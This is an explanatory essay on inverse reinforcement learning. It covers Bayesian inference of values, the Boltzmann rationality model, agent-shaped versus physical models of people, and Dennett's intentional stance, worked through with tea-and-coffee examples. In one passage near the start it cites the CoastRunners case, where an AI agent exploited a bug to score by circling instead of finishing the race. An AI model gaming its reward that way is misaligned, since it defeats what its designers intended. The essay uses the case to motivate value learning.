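# Choosing a Model of Humans for Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Agent-Shaped Models and Physical Descriptions

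## How values are inferred from behaviour, and where the human model comes in

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone values from what they do. IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

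Part of the interest in IRL comes from AI safety. Programmers often write reward functions by hand, and sometimes get them wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. A reward function for everything people care about would be far harder to write, but nobody would have to write it if a machine could infer it by watching people.

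Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires a human model, which is an assumption about how their values, beliefs, options and mistakes lead to what they do. Someone who makes tea may prefer tea, but they may also wrongly believe that the coffee has run out, or they may have reached half asleep for the nearest tin. An observer has to make assumptions about these possibilities to infer what the person prefers.

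### One person, two drinks

A person is in a kitchen at ten at night, with tea and coffee in the cupboard. The state is everything relevant to the choice of drink, such as the time and what is in the cupboard. The actions are making tea and making coffee. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Coffee before noon, tea after" and "tea nine times in ten" are both policies. The reward function assigns a number to each drink, say 1 for a cup of tea and 2 for a cup of coffee.

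People also choose with an eye to what comes later, and coffee at ten may mean lying awake at two. The quantity that captures this is Q(s,a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, E[V(s')]$$

Here R is the immediate reward, s' is the state that follows, V(s') is the total reward expected from there on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose coffee brings a one-in-three chance of a bad night, which the person counts as −10, and γ is 0.9. Then Q for coffee is 2 + 0.9 × (1/3) × (−10) = −1, while Q for tea, which leads to an ordinary night worth 0, stays at 1. Tea is the better choice by 2, even though the person likes coffee more. An observer whose human model left out the bad night would see the person choose tea and wrongly infer that they like tea more.

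From here on, the example leaves out the night. With one cup and nothing after it, Q equals the reward, so "prefers tea by 2" means that tea's reward is 2 higher than coffee's.

### Inference with Bayes' theorem

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour at all optimal, as *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic: pick the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead kept all the candidates and gave each a probability:

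$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

P(reward), the prior, is how plausible a reward function was before anyone watched the person. P(behaviour | reward), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that reward function would have acted as this person did. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior, which is what the observer should believe after watching.

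The human model is the term P(behaviour | reward). The record of behaviour is only a list of cups, and the prior only covers what people want, so neither describes how wants lead to actions. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's rationality and biases. They note that the likelihood is undefined, and the formula gives no result, until someone assigns probabilities to the different planners.

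Ramachandran and Amir filled the gap by having the observer assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that the person's policy stays the same over time, whatever they have seen or done before. The fixed policy lets the observer treat each choice as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities together. It means, for example, that the tea drinker is not slowly acquiring a taste for tea and is not sick of it by the third cup.

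### The Boltzmann rule

For the likelihood itself, Ramachandran and Amir used an exponential formula that is still the usual choice:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q(s,a))$$

A person who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. The parameter β sets how consistent they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers usually fix one value of β for a whole dataset, though *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

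Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies the standard way of training chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. Much of its popularity comes from convenience (Ramachandran and Amir call their version "easy to reason with"), but Pitis gives a more principled argument. It assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the gap between their Q-values, and that better actions are always more likely. If the options are tea, coffee and water, the tea-to-coffee probability ratio must equal the tea-to-water ratio times the water-to-coffee ratio, while the corresponding gaps in Q add up. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so the choice probabilities must follow the Boltzmann rule.

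This endorsement is weaker than it may look. The argument needs at least three actions; with only tea and coffee on offer, many other rules meet the same conditions. Pitis also proposes the conditions as standards for how an artificial agent should choose, which is not evidence that people choose that way. And the condition on ratios is implausible when options resemble each other. If tea and coffee are equally good, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If the same coffee is then offered in a blue cup and a green cup, and these count as two actions, the probability of tea drops to one third, although nothing a tea drinker would care about has changed.

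### What three cups of tea show

Let β be 1, and let the observer start with two hypotheses that seem equally likely: the person prefers tea by 2, or prefers coffee by 2. Under the tea hypothesis the Boltzmann rule puts the probability of making tea at

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 1} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

and under the coffee hypothesis at about 0.12. The person makes tea. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior probability that this person prefers tea is 0.88. Each further cup of tea multiplies the odds by another 7.39. After three cups they stand at about 403 to 1, a probability of 0.998. A cup of coffee would divide the odds by the same factor and undo one cup of tea.

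The table gives the posterior probability of "prefers tea by 2" under four human models. The last column is for a reversed rule, in which the person tends to pick what they like less.

| Observed | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0 | Reversed, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tea | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Three teas | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Ten teas | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

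A lower β makes the observer less confident about which drink the person prefers but doesn't change which drink the observer infers, except when β is zero and choices carry no information. The predictions depend only on β multiplied by the strength of the preference, so a preference of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a preference of 1 with β = 2. Choices between two drinks therefore can't distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a mild one.

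The reversed column is more troubling. Its formula differs from the Boltzmann rule by one minus sign, with exp(−β Q(s,a)) instead of exp(β Q(s,a)). Under it, a person who prefers coffee by 2 makes tea 88% of the time. The same three cups that made a preference for tea nearly certain now make a preference for coffee nearly certain. Mindermann and Armstrong show this in general form: reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour the same, because the two reversals cancel. Watching more cups will therefore never distinguish a person who likes tea and tends to choose what they like from one who likes coffee and tends to choose what they dislike, since both descriptions predict every cup equally well.

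More data does correct a bad prior under the ordinary rule, provided the prior has not ruled out the truth altogether. If the observer had begun by thinking a preference for coffee nine times as likely as a preference for tea, three cups of tea would still bring the odds to about 45 to 1 in favour of tea. But with the reversed rule, each extra cup makes the observer surer of the wrong answer, if the person does in fact tend to choose what they like.

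Hardly anyone would propose the reversed rule for a real person, since people surely do mostly choose the drinks they like. But the observer has to assume this about people, because the choices of drink alone can't show it. A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary people too. Suppose someone prefers coffee but mistakenly takes tea every morning because its tin stands in front. The Boltzmann rule treats errors as independent, so it counts ten such mornings as ten separate pieces of evidence that the person prefers tea. Mindermann and Armstrong make the same criticism of noisy rationality in general, that repeated mistakes throw off the inference.

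### Why not just copy the person

A machine could instead imitate the person, recording what they do in each state and doing the same, without a reward function or a model of the person's mistakes. People use IRL mainly because they want the machine to act well in situations nobody has demonstrated, or to do better than the person it learned from.

The benefit of inferring values is easiest to see in new situations. A machine that has only copied a person's habit of taking the left-hand tin can't use that habit in another kitchen, but one that has inferred what the person likes to drink can work out a new policy there. This is why Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most transferable representation of a task.

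A system can do better than the person it learns from only if it has a model of that person's mistakes to separate errors from behaviour worth copying. A faithful copy of someone who makes the wrong drink when half asleep will make the wrong drink too. Paul Christiano, writing on inferring goals, observes that a perfectly accurate model of a human leads to mimicry "and no farther".

There is evidence that a machine can outperform its demonstrator, at least on narrow tasks. In the 2019 work on suboptimal demonstrations, an algorithm received demonstrations ranked from worse to better and inferred a reward function that explained the ranking. Agents trained on that reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method relied heavily on the ranking to identify which behaviour fell short, and ordinary observation of a person comes with no such labels. *Better-than-Demonstrator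 Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee an improvement over the demonstrator. The demonstrator has to be far enough from optimal, the inferred reward has to be close enough to the true one, and the machine's new policy has to visit roughly the states that an optimal policy would.

Researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, adding the next word or piece of a word as an action, and the reward as unknown. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares training a small model to copy example answers with training it on a reward inferred from them. With 4,000 examples, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's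 in 79.0% of comparisons after copying alone, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Training on the inferred reward without copying first reached 72.1%, so with this much data it worked as a supplement to imitation. With 500 examples, it did better than copying, at 64.6% against 57.9%.

These numbers are better evidence about the usefulness of an explicit reward than about human values. The example answers came from another AI system, GPT-5.1, and the reward measured how closely an answer resembled them on eight features. Maximising that resemblance assumes something about how behaviour relates to what is good.

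Bayes' theorem does not restrict the choice of human model, P(behaviour | reward). Any rule that assigns a probability to behaviour given a "reward" can serve, even if that "reward" is not a preference. Charlie Steiner, who has written on how AI systems might learn human values, warned that without an agent-shaped model an AI could end up with a physical description of the person as its "model" and the laws of physics as the "values". The theorem therefore leaves open what kind of model is needed for the inferred reward to count as what the person values.

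## What makes a model of a person agent-shaped

A model of a person is agent-shaped if it explains their behaviour as choices among options, based on their preferences and beliefs. Such a model has four parts: a set of options, beliefs about what each option leads to, a ranking of outcomes that serves as the person's preferences, and a rule that selects an option using the other three.

Suppose someone makes tea one evening. An agent-shaped model of them might contain a preference for coffee, the options of tea and coffee, a belief that the coffee tin is empty, and a rule that they choose whatever they expect to enjoy most. This model predicts tea. If the person learns that there is coffee after all, the belief changes but the preference stays the same, and the model predicts coffee. A policy such as "tea on nine evenings in ten" may fit the record of what they drink just as well, but it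 doesn't rank the drinks, so we couldn't tell from it whether the person would be glad of some coffee.

The Boltzmann rule also gives a model with all four parts. The reward function ranks outcomes, the actions are the options, the expectation over the next state stands for beliefs, and the exponential formula is the selection rule. But a number labelled "reward" plays the role of preferences only if the selection rule steers towards it. It is doubtful that the reversed rule meets this condition, since it steers away from the number labelled "reward".

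Charlie Steiner, who coined the term "agent-shaped", says that a model of him is no help if no part of it plays the role of preferences, however well it predicts what he does. He suggests that preferences might appear in a search over actions or future states. But he admits that nobody has yet defined the set of agent-shaped models. He counts this among the steps that require "magic", his word for things that ought to be possible but that no one knows how to do. Mathematical tests of agency are one attempt at a definition. Until there is one, the four parts serve as a working description.

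### Competent preferences

Steiner calls a preference competent if modelling the person as an agent who has it helps to predict their behaviour across a wide range of situations, especially ones they might expect to face. In his example, a person may sincerely say they prefer two bananas to one. The preference is still incompetent if their answer varies with the wording of the question or the order in which they read the arguments, and if supposing that they have it explains nothing else about them.

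Competence doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can competently prefer two, if that hypothesis helps to explain how they have reacted to getting one. Competence also differs from importance, because people can be muddled about things they care deeply about and consistent about trivial purchases. Steiner doubts that a preference with almost no predictive value can matter very much, but this is debatable. How someone wants to be treated when they are dying may matter enormously to them and predict very little of what they do before then.

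To compare whole models of a person, Steiner suggests a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{bits of predictive usefulness} - \text{bits of complexity}$$

In an invented example, a person makes tea on 160 of 200 evenings and coffee on the other 40. The person has work to finish on 40 of the 200 evenings and makes coffee on 35 of those. Model A contains a preference for tea and gives tea a probability of 0.8 every evening. Model B contains a preference for tea on ordinary evenings and for coffee on work evenings, and gives the preferred drink a probability of 0.95.

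Guessing which of two drinks a person will make by tossing a coin leaves one bit of uncertainty per evening. A model that gave probability p to the drink the person actually made saves 1 + log₂ p bits, which is negative if p was below one half. Model A saves 0.678 bits on each tea evening and loses 1.322 on each coffee evening, so its usefulness is 160 × 0.678 − 40 × 1.322 = 55.6 bits. Model B is right on 190 evenings and wrong on 10, so its usefulness is 142.7 bits. Suppose the complexity is 20 bits for A and 60 for B, figures made up for this example because there is no agreed language for writing down models of people.

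| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 20 | 60 |
| Usefulness over 20 evenings | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Score over 20 evenings | −14.4 | −45.7 |
| Usefulness over 200 evenings | 55.6 | 142.7 |
| Score over 200 evenings | 35.6 | 82.7 |

The row for 20 evenings assumes the same proportions. Over that period both models do worse than tossing a coin, which scores zero, but the simpler model scores higher than the other. Model B overtakes Model A after about 92 evenings. Steiner specifies that predictive usefulness must be measured over some timescale, and the choice of timescale can evidently change which preferences we attribute to the person.

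Suppose the person switches on a desk lamp whenever they have work. The rule "coffee when the lamp is on, tea when it is off" predicts exactly as well as Model B. If it takes 40 bits to write down, it scores 102.7 and has the best score. But it contains no preferences. Steiner therefore compares scores only among agent-shaped models, so the result depends a good deal on a notion that is left undefined.

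### Values and the ideal gas law

The models in the table cover only what one person drinks in the evening. Steiner thinks this narrow scope is fine, and compares values to the ideal gas law rather than to the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles. The gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. It works well for thin gases and badly for very dense or very cold ones. "Prefers tea in the evening" is likewise a useful regularity with a limited range, and it need not follow from a complete theory of the person.

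Values of this kind can conflict. Steiner's desire for bacon and his desire to stay slim both help to predict what he does, so both are competent, and they need not come from a single ranking. A more detailed description of him does not refute these desires, just as tracking the molecules in a tyre does not refute the gas law. But while physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules and work out where it will fail, nobody can do the same for a preference. An observer therefore has less warning when a situation is too strange for the preference to apply.

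In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, Steiner says that human values appear only in a narrow zone of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A commenter objected that his values weren't separate from biology, since he wanted his body to stay healthy. Steiner replied that "healthy" is an abstract word that doesn't specify what each organ or cell should be doing. The difference could matter later, because someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve a particular biological description of their body would refuse.

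### Options within human reach

People do not take the actions that would cure cancer, although some of those actions are physically possible. If a cure can be written down, some sequence of keystrokes would produce it, and a person could physically type that sequence. As Steiner points out, this does not imply that people prefer cancer.

An observer who is wrong about the person's options would conclude that the person prefers no cure. Suppose the observer assumes that the person can either type out the cure or make tea, and compares two hypotheses, that the person prefers a cure by 10 or that they prefer no cure by 10. With β = 1, and ignoring any pleasure in the tea, one evening of making tea multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers no cure" by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

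The observer can avoid the mistake by leaving the cure out of the options, because the person has no way of finding it, or by keeping it in and modeling the person as not knowing which keys to press. Either way, the evening at the kettle no longer counts as evidence about whether they want cancer cured. Other cases are harder. For example, each further cigarette is evidence that a smoker wants to smoke if the observer counts quitting as an option, but not otherwise. Steiner falls back on common sense about which actions are available, and connects the question to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should be inferred, interpreted or combined.

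The limits apply to the rest of the world as well. *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, another of Steiner's essays, considers an AI that has to learn that someone wants to eat a strawberry. It argues that the AI can't do this by building the most accurate model of the world it can and then adding a rule that one object, the person, is an agent with desires, because "eat" and "strawberry" also belong to a human way of seeing things. A strawberry in this sense is something a person can pick, buy or put in their mouth. The psychologist James J. Gibson called such possibilities affordances. A door affords opening and locking to most people, and an experienced thief may see ways round it that others miss. So the model needs to describe the whole situation in terms of what this person can do in it.

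### Dennett's three stances

People build agent-shaped models of one another all the time. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes this as one of three strategies for predicting things.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock breaks or is in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as extreme cold, that prediction fails and we have to return to the physical stance.

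The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Under Dennett's rules, the beliefs we attribute to the agent are mostly truths that bear on its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trusted friend's mistake. The desires start from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and any odd or harmful desire also needs a special explanation. We start by assuming that the agent reasons perfectly and revise downwards.

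These rules supply three of the four parts directly and leave the options to the observer's knowledge of what people can do. They also add a lot of information that is not in anyone's behaviour. The familiar list of desires serves as the prior P(reward) does in Bayesian IRL, and the presumption that people reason well is part of the human model. Steiner adds that the stance is a family of strategies for understanding people, which differs from assuming that everyone is the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks.

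### The Martians and real patterns

If the intentional stance is only a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics, perhaps preferences are too. Robert Nozick raised an objection of this kind, and Dennett developed it into a story about Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. They don't need to treat people as agents, because they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will show the closing level of the Dow Jones.

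Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict each finger movement on the telephone and each vibration of the vocal cords. The broker could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways, with other movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett says that if the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern despite their perfect predictions. They do not know which differences in the broker's movements or words would have mattered.

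In another scene, a Martian competes at prediction with an Earthling who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband. He is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many details, including the braking at a junction that prevents a collision five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to someone who didn't think in terms of beliefs and desires. Dennett concedes that the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with the Earthling is already treating one human being as having beliefs.

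In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the mathematics of compression to test whether a pattern is real. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and then added random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter if there are few enough exceptions. For example, if the rule takes 100 bits and each exception about 10, a frame with ten exceptions takes about 200 bits. By this criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

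Steiner's score measures almost the same thing. It is positive when a model and its corrections are together shorter than a plain list of the data. A list of 200 evening drinks takes 200 bits. Stating Model B takes 60 bits and correcting its predictions takes about 57 more, for a total of about 117, so the preferences in Model B describe a real pattern. After only 20 evenings, neither model has a positive score, because the list is 20 bits long and stating either model takes at least that many.

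Compression supports the claim that preferences can be real without being objects in the brain, but it does not make them the only real pattern in a person. Dennett accepts that one observer may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors while another uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and that both may do well by betting on the patterns they use. He also allows that two different sets of beliefs and desires could fit one person about equally well. He grants that physical predictions beat intentional ones when the calculation is feasible, which for people it almost never is. A machine with far more computing power might be able to do more of the calculation, and the difficulty would then give it less reason to describe people as agents.

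### A ball, a thermostat, a chess program and a habit

We can predict a thrown ball's path from its speed and direction. Describing the ball as an agent that wants to reach the ground and believes that its present path leads there adds nothing to the prediction. Dennett discusses a similar case, the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and invented the beliefs and desires to fit. Under Steiner's score, the invented desire uses bits and saves none. The prediction also doesn't involve any options for the object to choose between. A ball that hits a fence drops, whereas a person crossing a field to get home will walk round the fence.

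A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because its set temperature serves as a preference and its sensor reading as a belief. It has two options, boiler on and boiler off, and a rule that compares the reading with the setting. The reading can even be wrong, as when a candle near the sensor keeps the boiler off in a cold room. Dennett is willing to credit the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, though hardly beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He sees no point at which simple devices end and real believers begin. In his view, a system's connections to the world become richer by degrees, until its beliefs could be about almost nothing else.

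Critics have found this view too broad. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich notes that it counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict the object's behavior by assuming that it will behave rationally. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, that we may explain behavior by beliefs and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat fails this condition because "switches the boiler on below 20 degrees" already covers everything it does. Since the thermostat has all four parts, Bennett's condition, or something like it, is a useful addition to them.

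An agent-shaped model fits a chess program easily. The options are the legal moves, the belief is the position on the board, the preference is for winning, and many programs select a move by searching through possible continuations. One goal accounts for thousands of different moves. Assuming that the program is trying to win rarely identifies its exact next move, but Dennett estimates that it usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal ones. He also imagines a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but they have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognises the chess player can instead predict White's move by looking for the best one.

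Habits are the most important of these cases for IRL because so much of what people do is habitual. Suppose someone reaches for the left-hand tin every morning, and it contains tea. An agent-shaped model with a preference for tea predicts this, and so does a rule that the person always reaches for the left-hand tin. The model and the rule make different predictions if somebody swaps that tin with a tin of coffee on the right. A person who wants tea will eventually notice and reach to the right. If they keep drinking coffee for weeks without caring, the rule described their behavior better, and they had no preference for tea.

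Someone who wants ice cream may walk to a shop, open a freezer or ask a friend, and these actions have little in common except the ice cream, whereas a habit of reaching to the left in one kitchen produces a single movement. This difference remains even if wanting is only a more complicated habit, as a behaviourist might argue. Dennett describes a view of this kind, in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, on which wanting ice cream means that eating it has been rewarding in the past and has left a tendency to do things that get ice cream. A model of a whole person will probably need habits to produce some actions and preferences to select others. It could still be agent-shaped, provided that the observer infers the person's values only from the actions that preferences select.

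An observer cannot tell from ten ordinary mornings which kind of action they are watching. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a related point about AI systems in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), and his reasoning also applies to people. If a system counts as an agent because the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour so far, that alone gives no reason to expect the stance to keep working in circumstances nobody has observed. In reply, jbkjr says that one can require the model to hold up in new circumstances, but that this takes further assumptions about how the system produces its behaviour. For the tea drinker, the further assumption is that they are choosing the tea rather than the tin.

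## How the laws of physics could be returned as a person's values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on how machines might learn what people value, Steiner writes that the observer needs a simplified, agent-shaped model of the person. Otherwise, an AI might learn that "the 'model' is a physical description of the human", with the laws of physics as the "values". Later in the series, he says he doesn't want an AI to model him in the most fine-grained way it can, because it could then count everything he did as something he wanted, or conclude that "the human wants to follow the laws of physics".

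Steiner doesn't explain how an algorithm would arrive at such an answer, but there are at least two ways. An observer could fit a physical simulator to the person and label the simulator's constants "values". Or the observer could keep the form of an agent, with options and a reward function, and treat the person's next physical state as something the person chooses. The second error is harder to notice because the model does contain a reward function, while a list of constants is fairly easy to recognize as something else.

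### Physical constants labelled as values

Let θ stand for whatever the observer infers with Bayes' theorem. In the kitchen example, θ was a preference for tea or coffee, and the Boltzmann rule linked it to the cups, but the theorem works the same way whatever θ represents. Suppose the observer replaces the choice rule with a simulator, P(next state | state, θ), where the state is the position and velocity of every part of the person's body and surroundings, and θ is a list of force laws and constants. The program runs the simulator with many values of θ, compares each run with a recording of the person, and prints the θ that fits best. If the programmer wrote it as an IRL program, it labels those force laws and constants "values".

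For example, suppose a person's arm swings loosely while they wait for the kettle. The program models the arm as a pendulum with an effective length ℓ of 0.4 metres, whose period is T = 2π√(ℓ/g). Each swing takes 1.27 seconds, so the best-fitting g is 4π²ℓ/T², or about 9.8 m/s². The program then returns this number, the acceleration due to gravity, as the person's values.

The program would return the same number for everyone on Earth, because tea drinkers and coffee drinkers obey the same laws. They differ physically in the arrangement of their brains, which belongs to the state, so any trace of the person's preferences is in the part that the observer calls the model. The estimate is still excellent by the usual statistical standards. Each further swing narrows it, and it holds in other kitchens, whereas in ordinary IRL even unlimited observation rarely singles out one reward function.

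We can catch this error by checking whether the numbers let us compare tea and coffee. A reward function does, but 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity, doesn't. This check is less reliable for a large statistical model that fits a thousand unlabelled numbers to each person. Some might reflect the person's tastes, and others their reaction time or which hand they favour. An observer who called the whole list "values" would be partly repeating the mistake.

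### Physics described as a choice

The laws of physics can be expressed as a reward function that affects behaviour only through a choice rule. An observer who requires θ to take this form, to prevent mislabelling, could therefore still get physics back as the person's values.

Let s be the person's physical state now, and let p(s'|s) be the probability, according to physics, that they are in state s' a moment later. Count every possible next state as an action, and assume that choosing a state brings it about. The reward for choosing s' is the natural logarithm of its probability:

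$$R(s,s') = \log p(s' \mid s)$$

If the person looks only one step ahead, Q is the same as R. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then gives

$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{e^{\log p(s' \mid s)}}{\sum_x e^{\log p(x \mid s)}} = \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{1} = p(s' \mid s)$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule is 1 because the probabilities of the next states add to 1. For example, three next states with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 get rewards of −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, and the Boltzmann rule turns these rewards back into the probabilities.

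This "agent" predicts exactly what the physics predicts, and formally it has all four parts of an agent-shaped model. Its options are the possible next states, its belief is that choosing a state produces that state, its preferences are the log-probabilities, and its selection rule is the Boltzmann rule. But when someone has just slipped on the stairs, they will almost certainly be lower down a moment later. Being lower down therefore has a reward near zero and hovering in mid-air has an enormous negative reward, so under this model the person prefers to fall.

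Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, derived the same reward function from general requirements. They observe that we might see purpose in a system with no explicit reward, because its dynamics make some histories more likely than others. They then require a reward to be a real number, to add up over successive events, and to be higher for more probable events. In their example, the reward of drinking coffee and eating a croissant should equal the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply while their rewards add, the reward has to be a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) concludes that any probability can be rewritten in the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule, including probabilities that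 have nothing to do with agents. For example, a 70% chance of rain would give the sky a reward for rain 0.85 higher than its reward for dry weather (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, taking the constant as 1).

The weak point is the requirement that more probable events be more desirable. It makes sense when designing an agent because, as Ortega and Braun argue, a good design makes the desired outcomes likely. But it is false as an assumption about a person's body, since someone with hay fever is very likely to sneeze in June and would much rather not.

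The construction also works for a person who plans ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise their discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of the choice, which is the average of −log(probability) and measures how unpredictable the choice is. The best policy for such an agent is a Boltzmann rule in which 1/λ does the work of β. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and v(s) the total value of being in state s:

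$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \, E[v(s')]$$

Setting λ = 1 and v = 0 gives log π again, now for an agent with any discount factor γ below 1. In each state, the average of log π is minus the entropy of the choice, which cancels the entropy bonus. Every future is then worth zero to the agent, so planning ahead doesn't change what it does. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, tacitly assumes that the demonstrator is short-sighted, as in the one-step version.

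The log-probability reward recovers a person's preference between two drinks perfectly if the person really is Boltzmann-rational about them. In the kitchen example, a preference for tea by 2 led to tea with probability 0.881 and coffee with probability 0.119, and the logarithms of these, −0.127 and −2.127, differ by exactly 2. The physical version goes wrong because its options are the physically possible states of the person's body a moment later, which the person can't choose between the way they can choose between tea and coffee.

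### A thrown ball and the principle of stationary action

Physicists have long had a description of this kind for objects without minds. The action of a moving object is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the time it moves. According to the principle of stationary action, the path an object takes between two points in a given time is one whose action hardly changes if we alter the path slightly.

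Suppose a 1-kilogram ball leaves a hand, goes straight up and returns two seconds later. Under normal gravity it rises 4.9 metres. The table compares this flight with three imaginary ones of the same duration. In one the ball stays in the hand, and in the other two its height follows a lower and a higher parabola over time.

| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
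| 3 | −27.2 |
| 4.9 (the real flight) | −32.0 |
| 7 | −26.1 |

The real flight has the lowest action of the four, and of all paths with the same start, end and duration. So we can describe the ball as if it compared all those paths and chose the one with the least action.

Newton's laws predict the same flight moment by moment from the ball's initial speed, so the apparent goal adds nothing to the prediction. The least-action calculation also assumes that the ball is back in the hand after two seconds, and a ball that lands on a roof doesn't then take another route to the hand. The real path doesn't always minimise the action, either. Over more than half an oscillation, the path of a weight on a spring has a stationary action but not the lowest one.

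For systems with random fluctuations, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) gives the probability of a path as proportional to exp(−A), so the most likely path has the smallest A. Physicists also call A an action, but it is a different quantity from the action in the table and mainly measures how far the path strays from the system's average drift. Adding up the log-probability reward, log p(s'|s), along a path gives the logarithm of the path's probability, which is −A plus a constant. An observer who inferred this reward from a person's movements would have recovered a standard formula of statistical physics and called it the person's values.

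### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah makes a more general argument, which doesn't need probabilities or physics. It concerns coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or else some other strategy would certainly serve it better. (A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, much as a reward function does.) In arguing about AI risk, some people took this to mean that a very intelligent AI would have to pursue goals. Shah replied that the theorems exclude no behaviour if an "outcome" can be a whole history of the world.

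His construction takes h to be everything that has happened so far and a to be the next action, and defines U(h,a) as 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score more. This works for a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example, of a creature twitching around on the ground, and notes that others had made the observation before Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point in one step, saying that for any history of behaviour, there is a utility function that ranks it above every other history.

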